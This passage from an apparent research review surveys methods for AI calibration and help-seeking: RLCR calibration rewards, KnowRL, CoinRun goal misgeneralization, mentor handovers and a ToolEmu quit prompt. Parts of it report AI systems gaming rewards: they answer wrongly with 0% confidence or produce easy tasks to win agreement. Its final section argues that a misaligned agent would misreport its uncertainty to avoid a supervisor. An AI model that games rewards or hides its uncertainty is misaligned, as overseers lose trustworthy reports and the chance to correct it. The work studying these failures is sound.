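| Prompting | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
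| Calibrated filter | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |
| Always declining | 0 | 0% | – |

Every method did worse than refusing all the questions. Reinforcement learning now scored slightly higher than the calibrated filter, which would fit the idea that learned caution carries over better than a fixed rule. But the difference is tiny, and scores varied too much between runs for it to mean much.

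The grading program marked some correct answers as wrong because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of them had been marked wrong but were correct. Correcting these errors raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, still no better than declining every question.

The selector could still tell right answers from wrong ones on the new questions. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, it assigned the right one higher confidence 79% of the time, compared with 85% on TriviaQA. The larger problem was that its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the answers it let through should have been right, but only 54% were. Terven and colleagues had set its probabilities using TriviaQA and did not adjust them for NQ-Open. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples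 of the new questions could probably correct much of this without retraining the model, but would first have to notice that the questions had changed.

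## Language models rewarded for stating accurate confidence

A user learns from a refusal only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold. A stated probability is more useful because a student may accept an answer at 60% confidence that a doctor would want to check. It also keeps the uncertainty signal separate from the decision to answer. Che and colleagues used this separation to avoid the collapse into refusing everything. But the probability has to be calibrated, and ordinary chat training tends to make calibration worse.

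### What chat training does to confidence

Researchers have described language models both as well calibrated and as overconfident. According to Plaut, each description is correct for different models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated and that their calibration improves as they become more capable. Researchers found overconfidence in models that developers had trained further for chat.

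In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. Chat models at every level of ability were poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right, and the predictions were better for more capable models.

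The 2024 version of the paper covered 14 chat models, which differed widely. GPT-4 Turbo gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then used just 20 labelled questions to choose the probability below which a model would decline to answer. This substantially improved the models' scores when a wrong answer lost one or two points, even though the probabilities were too high.

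Multiple-choice questions are unusually simple, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions, if one samples several answers and groups them by meaning.

Rewarding a model for right answers could distort its probabilities. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Models learn to predict text using the logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives A its true probability of 70%. The average loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.76 if the model gives A a probability of 90%. If developers instead give one point for each right answer, a model that picks A 70% of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions, while one that always picks A is right on 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards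 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

### Why the reward needs two parts

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for accurate confidence. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

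reward = c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 60%, they earn 0.84 and −0.36.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so for any given answer, a model gets the best expected score by stating p as its confidence. But an honest model still loses p(1 − p), which is zero only for answers that are certain to be right or certain to be wrong. If the Brier score were the whole reward, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, so the model would get a higher reward for the wrong answer.

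With the point for a right answer, the average reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

An answer with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, and a deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Claiming 90% confidence in the 60% answer would lower the average score by 0.09.

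The logarithmic loss also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit, so they can outweigh the point for a right answer. An answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, again less than a deliberately wrong answer would. Damani and colleagues showed this problem in a small game where a model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds, then had to predict the next draw. After training with the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time and was never right. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time.

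RLCR's reward is closely related to the rewards for declining. In the contest by Terven and colleagues, with a confidence threshold of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0. Stating 70% confidence is like answering at every threshold below 0.7 and declining at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 0.455 and a wrong one −0.245, half of what RLCR gives. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and the user can pick one later. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved the more general result that developers can weight the thresholds differently without giving the model a reason to lie about its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose.

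### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question required two of its original paragraphs. The researchers removed neither from a third of the questions, one from another third and both from the rest, so some questions lacked the necessary evidence. The model reasoned, gave its answer, wrote what might be wrong with it, and then stated its confidence.

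They compared this model with one that earned a point for each right answer and had to state its confidence only during testing. They also paired the comparison model with an estimator, another 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the comparison model's answers were right. The estimator could be used in a run-time rule without changing the model that answers.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The six other datasets cover trivia, science, common sense and maths.

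| Method | HotpotQA: answers right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: answers right | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate estimator | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

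If the signal is the model's own stated confidence, RLCR works much better than the ordinary reward. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was near certainty for almost every answer, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy.

The separate estimator is a much stronger competitor. On HotpotQA it came close to RLCR, and even the average probability of the words in the ordinary model's answer separated right from wrong slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. Those word probabilities were badly calibrated, but a developer could correct that with some labelled examples. The case for RLCR therefore depends mainly on unfamiliar questions, and the averages there hide large differences:

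| Dataset | RLCR: answers right | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, separate estimator | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
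| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

RLCR has a lower average calibration error than the separate estimator only because of SimpleQA. Without that dataset, the estimator would be slightly ahead, with an average error of 0.16 against 0.18. RLCR was too confident on the hardest questions and not confident enough on the easiest, which would happen if the model carried over a general level of confidence from HotpotQA and adjusted it too little. On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model looks best calibrated only because it gives nearly full confidence to every answer and happens to be right 91% of the time.

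RLCR had the higher AUROC on all six datasets, which is better evidence that its confidence carries over to new subjects. It also avoided the estimators' worst failures. A second estimator, which differed only in its training loss, had a calibration error of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K.

When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 maths problems instead, RLCR's advantage over a separate estimator nearly disappeared. On other subjects, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.27 and 0.57 for the better estimator, but it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (50.9% against 52.5%). On maths, the estimator separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did.

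In a variant of the maths run, the researchers first trained the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Its calibration error on other subjects fell to 0.18, but its accuracy also fell, to 43.8%. The researchers found that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer, a habit from the maths training. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn it against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

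### Where the improvement comes from

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model analyse its doubts before stating its confidence. When the researchers told the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA to skip the analysis, its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the ordinary model to write one, its error fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also more than halved the length of responses on HotpotQA, which may justify the loss of calibration where computing time is expensive.

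Damani and colleagues also tested whether a model should learn to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. They started with the trained ordinary model and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. It kept its accuracy, and its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.25. But its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. They suggest that learning the two together may help, or that a model already trained only for correctness may be a poor starting point. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

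RLCR also improved calibration in two other models of similar size. On unfamiliar datasets, replacing the correctness reward with RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.48 to 0.20 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 in Qwen3-8B, and accuracy changed little. On HotpotQA, however, Qwen3-8B still had an error of 0.23 with RLCR.

### When wrong answers pay

Tan and colleagues tested whether language models learn to answer wrongly when the reward favours it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on two sets of maths problems, HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. When the reward was only the Brier score or only the logarithmic loss, the model answered no more than 0.04% of the questions correctly in any dataset.

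The percentages of right answers on the altered HotpotQA also show a subtler failure:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
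| Logarithmic loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With twice the Brier penalty, an answer with a chance p of being right and an honestly stated confidence scores p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores higher on those questions by giving up and reporting 0% confidence, which scores zero. With the logarithmic loss, giving up is better below about 65%. As expected from this calculation, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, and it sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer who looked only at calibration might miss the problem, because wrong answers given with 0% confidence are perfectly calibrated.

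The arithmetic shows which rewards can cause this failure, but not when they will. Doubling the Brier penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary HotpotQA or one of the maths datasets, but reduced it almost to zero on the other maths dataset. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with correctness minus logarithmic loss on their own altered HotpotQA, and it still answered 59.5% of ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly. A reward that passes the arithmetic test can also train badly. One lowered accuracy on the easier problems in DeepMath-103K, the harder maths dataset, from 53% to 33%.

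That reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and the logarithmic loss, penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, which some developers may want. It is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true chance is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by about 0.08 and stating 40% lowers it by about 0.04. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. A perfect learner would state 60% under both rewards, but Tan and colleagues found that rewards with a heavier penalty for overconfidence tended to produce less confident models. A developer can therefore choose which way a model errs when training falls short of perfect calibration.

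### What the training changes inside the model

If chat training distorts a model's uncertainty without removing it, a reward for accurate confidence may only have to teach the model to report the uncertainty it already represents. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. For a stated confidence q, their reward was 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's reward. Training reduced calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

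The researchers then examined the model's internal state as it stated its confidence, and translated the state at each layer into the digit it favoured. Before training, the final layers favoured high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favoured low confidence for many wrong answers, though the arrangement of the model's internal representations changed little overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal already present in the original model.

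This explanation fits the finding that chat models' probabilities still predict which answers are right, and it would explain why accuracy hardly changes. But the measurements only compare the model before and after training, so they don't show that the earlier signal caused the later confidence. If the explanation is correct, this kind of training would help little on questions where the model has no internal sign that it is wrong.

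Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable, so that another program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

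The model's accuracy rose from 18% to 29% across six datasets, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Part of the accuracy gain may have come from learning the required format, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. The marker changed the model's later layers more than the confidence reward did, which suggests the model had to learn something new to use it.

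Neither signal separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so neither shows whether looking up a fact would help.

### Does consistency show knowledge?

RLCR needs an answer key, because its reward depends on whether each answer was right. *KnowRL*, a method by Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, replaces the key with the model's agreement with itself. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model invents tasks that it believes it can do, and others that it believes it cannot.
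2. It judges each task eight times as feasible or infeasible.
3. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to update the model, which then invents new tasks.

The reward is 1 if all eight judgements agree and 0.625 if they split five to three. The method could work on subjects where nobody has an answer key. Kale and Dhami describe it as needing no external supervision, although people checked the 100 starting examples.

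Over 30 rounds, agreement between the tasks a model invented and its later judgements of them rose from 34% to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39% to 48% in Qwen2.5-7B. But this test measures much the same thing as the reward. A model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward for each one, while a model that was rightly unsure about a borderline task would earn less. Inconsistent answers can reveal ignorance, as when a chatbot gives three different titles for the same dissertation, but consistent answers are weaker evidence of knowledge because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

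Kale and Dhami noticed that some models gamed the reward by producing tasks that were too simple or too complex, or by using phrases that made agreement likely. They therefore filtered out repetitive and badly formed tasks, and any that mentioned giveaways such as images or video. These filters make the tasks more varied, but they don't check whether the judgements are correct.

The examples also show that "infeasible" had several meanings. One example was a request for a definitive account of what caused a mass extinction 250 million years ago, which nobody can give. Another was a request for the best way to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model may refuse that task because it is harmful, so agreement that it is "infeasible" is weak evidence of what the model knows how to do.

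The only outside test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from a benchmark called SelfAware. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of relevant questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 56% to 63% for Llama and from 62% to 68% for Qwen. This is evidence of improvement because people had labelled the questions. But if the researchers calculated F1 for unanswerable questions alone, a model that called every question unanswerable would be perfectly consistent and score 67% without distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

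It is also unclear how the reward produced the improvement. Kale and Dhami list a temperature of 0 for the eight judgements, which should make a model give almost the same output every time. The judgements would then nearly always agree, and the reward would barely differ between tasks. Training with random rewards would show whether the agreement mattered, but they compared the trained models only with the original ones.

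## Game-playing and tool-using agents that ask for help

An agent has to decide at every step of a task whether to carry on or ask for help, whereas a model that answers a question can state its confidence once, at the end. By the time the agent's uncertainty signal rises, it may already have done the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in a video game called CoinRun.

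### Running past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps and enemies, and scores only by touching a coin, which earns 10 points. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent trained this way collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the wall, still clearing the gaps and avoiding the enemies.

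They call this *goal misgeneralization*: under distribution shift, an agent keeps its skills but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that fell into the first gap would instead have lost its skills. The formal definition requires a low reward in the new conditions and, on average over the agent's behaviour τ,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

Here p_agt is the probability of that behaviour averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and p_dev is its probability averaged over unoptimised policies. An agent that pursues a reward for moving right is likely to run straight to the wall, while one that presses buttons at random is very unlikely to do so.

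"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, just as tank type and brightness both fitted every photograph in the tank story. The agent still touches some of the moved coins because many lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent collected 59% of the moved coins. So a success rate above zero does not show that the agent is looking for coins.

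Making the training levels slightly more varied fixes this particular failure. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. But someone has to know beforehand that the coin's position will change, and the CoinRun levels already varied in almost every other respect. The amount of variation an agent needs is also hard to predict. In a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

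### Help for one step at a time

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. At each step, if an uncertainty signal crossed a threshold, the mentor chose the next action, and control then returned to the agent.

The researchers set the thresholds using familiar levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever the probability of its preferred action was in the lowest 20% of values recorded on those levels, so it would ask on about 20% of steps. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

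Five of the signals came from the agent's action probabilities, such as the highest probability or how evenly the probabilities were spread. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, and there was no significant difference between them. However, the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin.

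Two other signals used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and uses distance from that point to measure unfamiliarity. One was applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it did clearly better than the action probabilities. The other was applied to the screen itself and did barely better. A coin takes up very few pixels, so moving it changes the picture less than a new background does.

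The researchers then had the agent ask for help at random, with the same probability at every step. This worked better than all five signals based on action probabilities and about as well as the novelty detectors. Random requests are spread throughout the level, so the mentor often steps in before the agent has passed the coin.

### Help for the rest of the level

In a follow-up study that Plaut summarises, Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made the handover permanent, so once the agent asks for help, the mentor plays the rest of the level. Plaut considers this more realistic where mistakes are serious and a supervisor would not want to return control to a doubtful agent.

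The baseline was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether the mentor should play it. If the agent alone averages 8 points and the mentor averages 10, giving the mentor a random half of the levels produces an average of 9. An uncertainty signal is useful only if it identifies the levels where the agent would fail well enough to raise the average above 9 with the same amount of help.

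An ensemble and both kinds of novelty detector did no better than this random choice. Two simple rules did best. One asked when the highest action probability fell below a threshold, and the other asked at every step with a fixed probability. The second is the same rule that served as the random baseline in 2024, but with a permanent handover it acts as a limit on how long the agent works alone. The chance that the agent has asked by step t is

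1 − (1 − q)ᵗ,

where q is the chance of asking at each step. With q at 1%, the agent has asked by step 20 in 18% of runs, by step 100 in 63% and by step 300 in 95%. An agent that touches the coin at step 20 has usually finished before it asks. An agent that has missed the coin and is standing at the wall will almost certainly ask before long, and the mentor can then go and get the coin.

The permanent handover may also explain why the confidence threshold did so much better than in 2024. An agent that asks for help at the wall and gets it for only one step may turn round again, but now that the handover is permanent, one late request is enough.

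Both explanations depend on the wall being harmless. Suppose touching it killed the agent, and the agent took 100 steps to reach it. With q at 1%, the agent would reach the wall without asking for help in 37% of runs. Raising q to 3% would reduce this to about 5%, but the mentor would take over many levels that the agent was about to complete. A confidence threshold would be no safer if the agent's confidence still fell only at the wall. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests repeating the experiment in a version of CoinRun where reaching the wrong goal is fatal.

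*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that loses points by pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had to visit a set of places in the right order, gaining points for each correct visit and losing them for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then introduced a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. An agent that follows this partner loses points from the first visit, long before anyone could say it had been working too long.

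### What the agent never learned to see

In both CoinRun studies, the agent asked for help according to a rule applied at run time. It had learned to play from the coin rewards alone, with no mentor present and no reward for asking. It did not learn from the mentor's actions afterward. A novelty detector needs its own training, but that training does not change the agent's policy.

Trinh and colleagues also trained two *help policies*, networks that chose at every step between the agent's action and the mentor's. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. But they were trained on levels with moved coins, so the results show how much room for improvement there was rather than what a developer could achieve without access to the new conditions.

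One help policy received the screen as input. It asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation leaves out the coin. Going right had always worked in training, so the agent did not need to represent anything else about where the points came from. A rule that uses only this representation cannot detect that the coin has moved. This is the best argument in the CoinRun results for changing the training, because ordinary training had discarded information that a later rule would need. The argument is not conclusive, because a detector that takes the screen as input could in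 principle detect the coin without any change to the agent, although Deep SVDD did not.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of 23 ways of deciding when to hand over to an expert. They tested these in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Agents lost points for each step of help, and the researchers averaged the results over several penalty sizes. The agents could not practise with the expert beforehand, so the researchers set thresholds by simulating the handover on the training tasks, with the trained agent acting as the expert and a deliberately undertrained agent as the one needing help.

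No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random was among the stronger methods. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions improved results only slightly in most environments, while replacing the rule with a help policy trained in those conditions improved them greatly in 10. The simplicity of the rules was therefore a bigger problem than badly set thresholds.

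In 15 environments, policies for deciding when to ask for help did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn easily extractable information about its own uncertainty. Language models may be an exception, since their probabilities help predict which answers are right.

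### Better signals for robots

Some robotics results are more encouraging about run-time rules. *VLAConf* (2026) uses 300 simulated episodes to test a score that estimates whether a robot will succeed at its task. The Mahalanobis score in the table measures novelty as the distance from familiar data, adjusted for how much those data normally vary.

| How the system chose episodes for help | Episodes with help | Success rate |
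|---|---|---|
| No help | 0% | 88.7% |
| At random | 18.3% | 90.3% |
| Mahalanobis novelty score | 20.0% | 90.3% |
| VLAConf's confidence score | 20.0% | 94.3% |

As in CoinRun, a standard novelty measure did no better than chance. An estimate of success did better, perhaps because many unfamiliar situations are harmless and some familiar ones are difficult. The confidence intervals for the last two rows overlap slightly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

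Developers can also train an agent to decide when to ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compared a learned help policy with threshold rules for an exploring robot, using offline simulations based on interventions by experts and novices. With the learned policy, the robot covered more ground, recovered faster and made more progress per request. These results support learning when to ask, but they do not show how well the policy would handle conditions unlike those in its data.

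### Learning from the answers

A CoinRun agent that gets help on one level will run past the coin on the next, because the help does not change its policy. Plaut proposes letting the agent learn from the mentor's demonstrations between levels, as the agent in the mentor theorem does. He knew of no study that had tried this on goal misgeneralization.

The 2% result is somewhat encouraging because moving the coin in a small share of levels was enough to change what the agent learned. But 2% of a long training run may still be far more levels than a person would want to demonstrate. When the agent asks for help also matters. If it asks only at the wall, it will collect demonstrations of how to get from the wall to the coin, and it might learn to go to the wall first.

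Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) had already used human help to teach agents about their *blind spots*, the situations where simulator training had left them wrong with no sign of the error. A person either demonstrated the task or corrected the agent, and a separate model learned from this feedback to predict where the agent would go wrong. For example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances won't have learned to pull over for one. If its sensors can't distinguish an ambulance from any other van, the feedback will look inconsistent, because the same action will be acceptable on one occasion and wrong on the next. The blind-spot model then has to estimate how often the action is wrong. This training from human feedback helps the car recognize when to hand over control, but doesn't teach it what to do about ambulances.

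The closest test of Plaut's proposal involves robots that learn tasks from demonstrations. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a method by Römer and colleagues. In each round, SAVE requests a few new demonstrations, prioritizing situations where an ensemble of robot policies disagrees, and then trains the policy on them. It needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than other ways of choosing them.

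To avoid the cost of an ensemble, Keller and colleagues replaced it with a score computed from the internal state of a single policy. The score compares a new situation with those in the training demonstrations. With a single demonstrated situation and a small correction left out, it is

u = 1 − k²,

where k is the similarity between the two situations, from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. When the robot learns from a new demonstration, its uncertainty about similar situations falls. This score chose demonstrations about as well as a two-policy ensemble, and took up to about 50 times less time to compute.

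SAVE uses its uncertainty signal to change the training data, so it is an example of uncertainty-aware training that works. But it was compared with other ways of choosing demonstrations, not with a robot that asked for help without learning from it. Keller and colleagues also found that the standard test mainly rewards a score for recognising which *tasks* lack demonstrations, and gives little evidence of whether it recognises unusual situations within a task, such as a moved coin. Their score also relies on the robot's internal state distinguishing unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, which the CoinRun agent's representation failed to do.

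### Training an agent to look things up

*KnowSelf* trains language agents to recognise when they need outside knowledge. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, start with records of successfully completed tasks and build the training data from the agent's own mistakes:

1. At each step of a record, the untrained agent predicts the next action. If it is right, the training example contains only that action.
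2. If it is wrong, the agent gets a second try. If that succeeds, the example contains the wrong action, a marker for reflection, the agent's reasoning and the right action.
3. If the second try fails too, the example contains a marker for knowledge, a relevant piece of advice from a prepared collection, and the right action.
4. The agent trains on these examples.
5. It then attempts the same steps again, and a second round of training teaches it to prefer the correct output to its own wrong ones.

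When the agent is running, it writes one of the markers if it needs to. If it writes the knowledge marker, another program looks up advice and adds it to the prompt. The agent's choice of marker is the uncertainty signal, and it changes both the training data and the behaviour the agent is taught.

The main part of the loss in step 5 is

−ln σ(β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β ln[π(y′)/π₀(y′)]),

where y is the correct output, y′ the wrong one, π and π₀ their probabilities now and before this round, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Qiao and colleagues set β at 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the correct output and halves that of the wrong one, the loss falls to 0.41. A further term keeps the probability of the correct output high in absolute terms.

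The researchers tested two small models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. ETO learns from trial and error without outside knowledge, and WKM supplies knowledge at every step.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters: success | Steps with knowledge | Gemma, 2 billion parameters: success | Steps with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 78.4% | 0% | 71.6% | 0% |
| WKM | 77.6% | 100% | 76.1% | 100% |
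| KnowSelf | 84.3% | 15% | 79.9% | 26% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, so KnowSelf's lead with the larger model is eight tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, KnowSelf led ETO by about 3 points with the larger model and 2 with the smaller.

It is less clear that the gain comes from agents knowing what they do not know. Both models did better when the researchers removed only the knowledge than when they removed only the reflection. Qiao and colleagues infer that the agents were often capable of the right action but stuck in a learned pattern. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at reconsidering. The labels also share R-Tuning's weakness of recording what the agent could do before training.

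To test KnowSelf on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained agents on three simple kinds of household task and tested them on three harder ones, which involved heating something, cooling something or putting away two objects. ETO succeeded on 5.9% of the two-object tasks, which would be one task in 17, and on none of the others. KnowAgent, which supplies knowledge at every step, failed at all three kinds. KnowSelf outperformed Reflexion, the strongest prompting-only method, on each kind. In this test, training that included the agent's own errors preserved performance, while training on correct actions alone led to almost complete failure.

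A run-time rule might have achieved some of this. Qiao and colleagues prompted two much larger models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to decide when to use knowledge, but they present only two examples of failure. They did not test an ordinarily trained agent that looked up advice whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, with lookups limited to the same 15% of steps.

### A prompt that lets the agent quit

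Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) made agents more cautious without training them. According to Plaut, one of the researchers, they used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model uses simulated tools over several turns. A second language model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. There was no obvious way to train a mentor for such varied tasks, so the cautious option was to quit.

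They ran 12 models on every task with three prompts. The first was the standard prompt, and the second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told the agent that it must quit if it could not rule out harm from its possible next actions, needed more information about its instructions or situation, or did not know enough to judge the consequences.

| Addition to the standard prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
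|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in listed situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The proprietary models' safety scores rose by 0.64 points, more than the average, though some of these models also lost more helpfulness. The difference between the two prompts suggests that the models could already recognise many risky situations but needed to be told what to do in them. Any user can add such a paragraph to a prompt, whereas training has to be worth its cost.

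Plaut points out that the experiment lacks a control. The longer prompt mentions negative consequences, care and safety as well as quitting, so a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting might have raised the scores just as much. The researchers plan to add this control. They also used only one benchmark, with a language model as the judge.

They also did not compare the prompt with training. A prompt can only draw on what earlier training has taught a model about danger, so the result is better evidence that today's models have caution they don't normally use than that training cannot add more. A CoinRun agent has no prompt to change, and it seems to have no representation of the coin that a prompt could draw on.

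### Would a misaligned agent ask?

Every method here relies on a signal from the agent or from a network that observes it. An agent that has learned the wrong goal and can predict what its supervisor will do has a reason to keep that signal low. If it values reaching the wall and expects the mentor to steer it to the coin, asking for help would keep it from the wall. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help.

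He replies that asking for help should be part of the training that aligns the agent, rather than a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned. The designer should make the agent uncertain about its own objective, so that asking serves its interests.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching the right goal, can try only one, and can give up 1 point to be told which is right. If it assigns a 50% probability to each of the coin and the wall, it expects 5 points from guessing and 9 from asking, so it asks. If it assigns 99% to the wall, it expects 9.9 points from going there, so it does not ask, even if the coin is the right goal. The agent has an incentive to ask only when its confidence in the more likely goal is below 90%.

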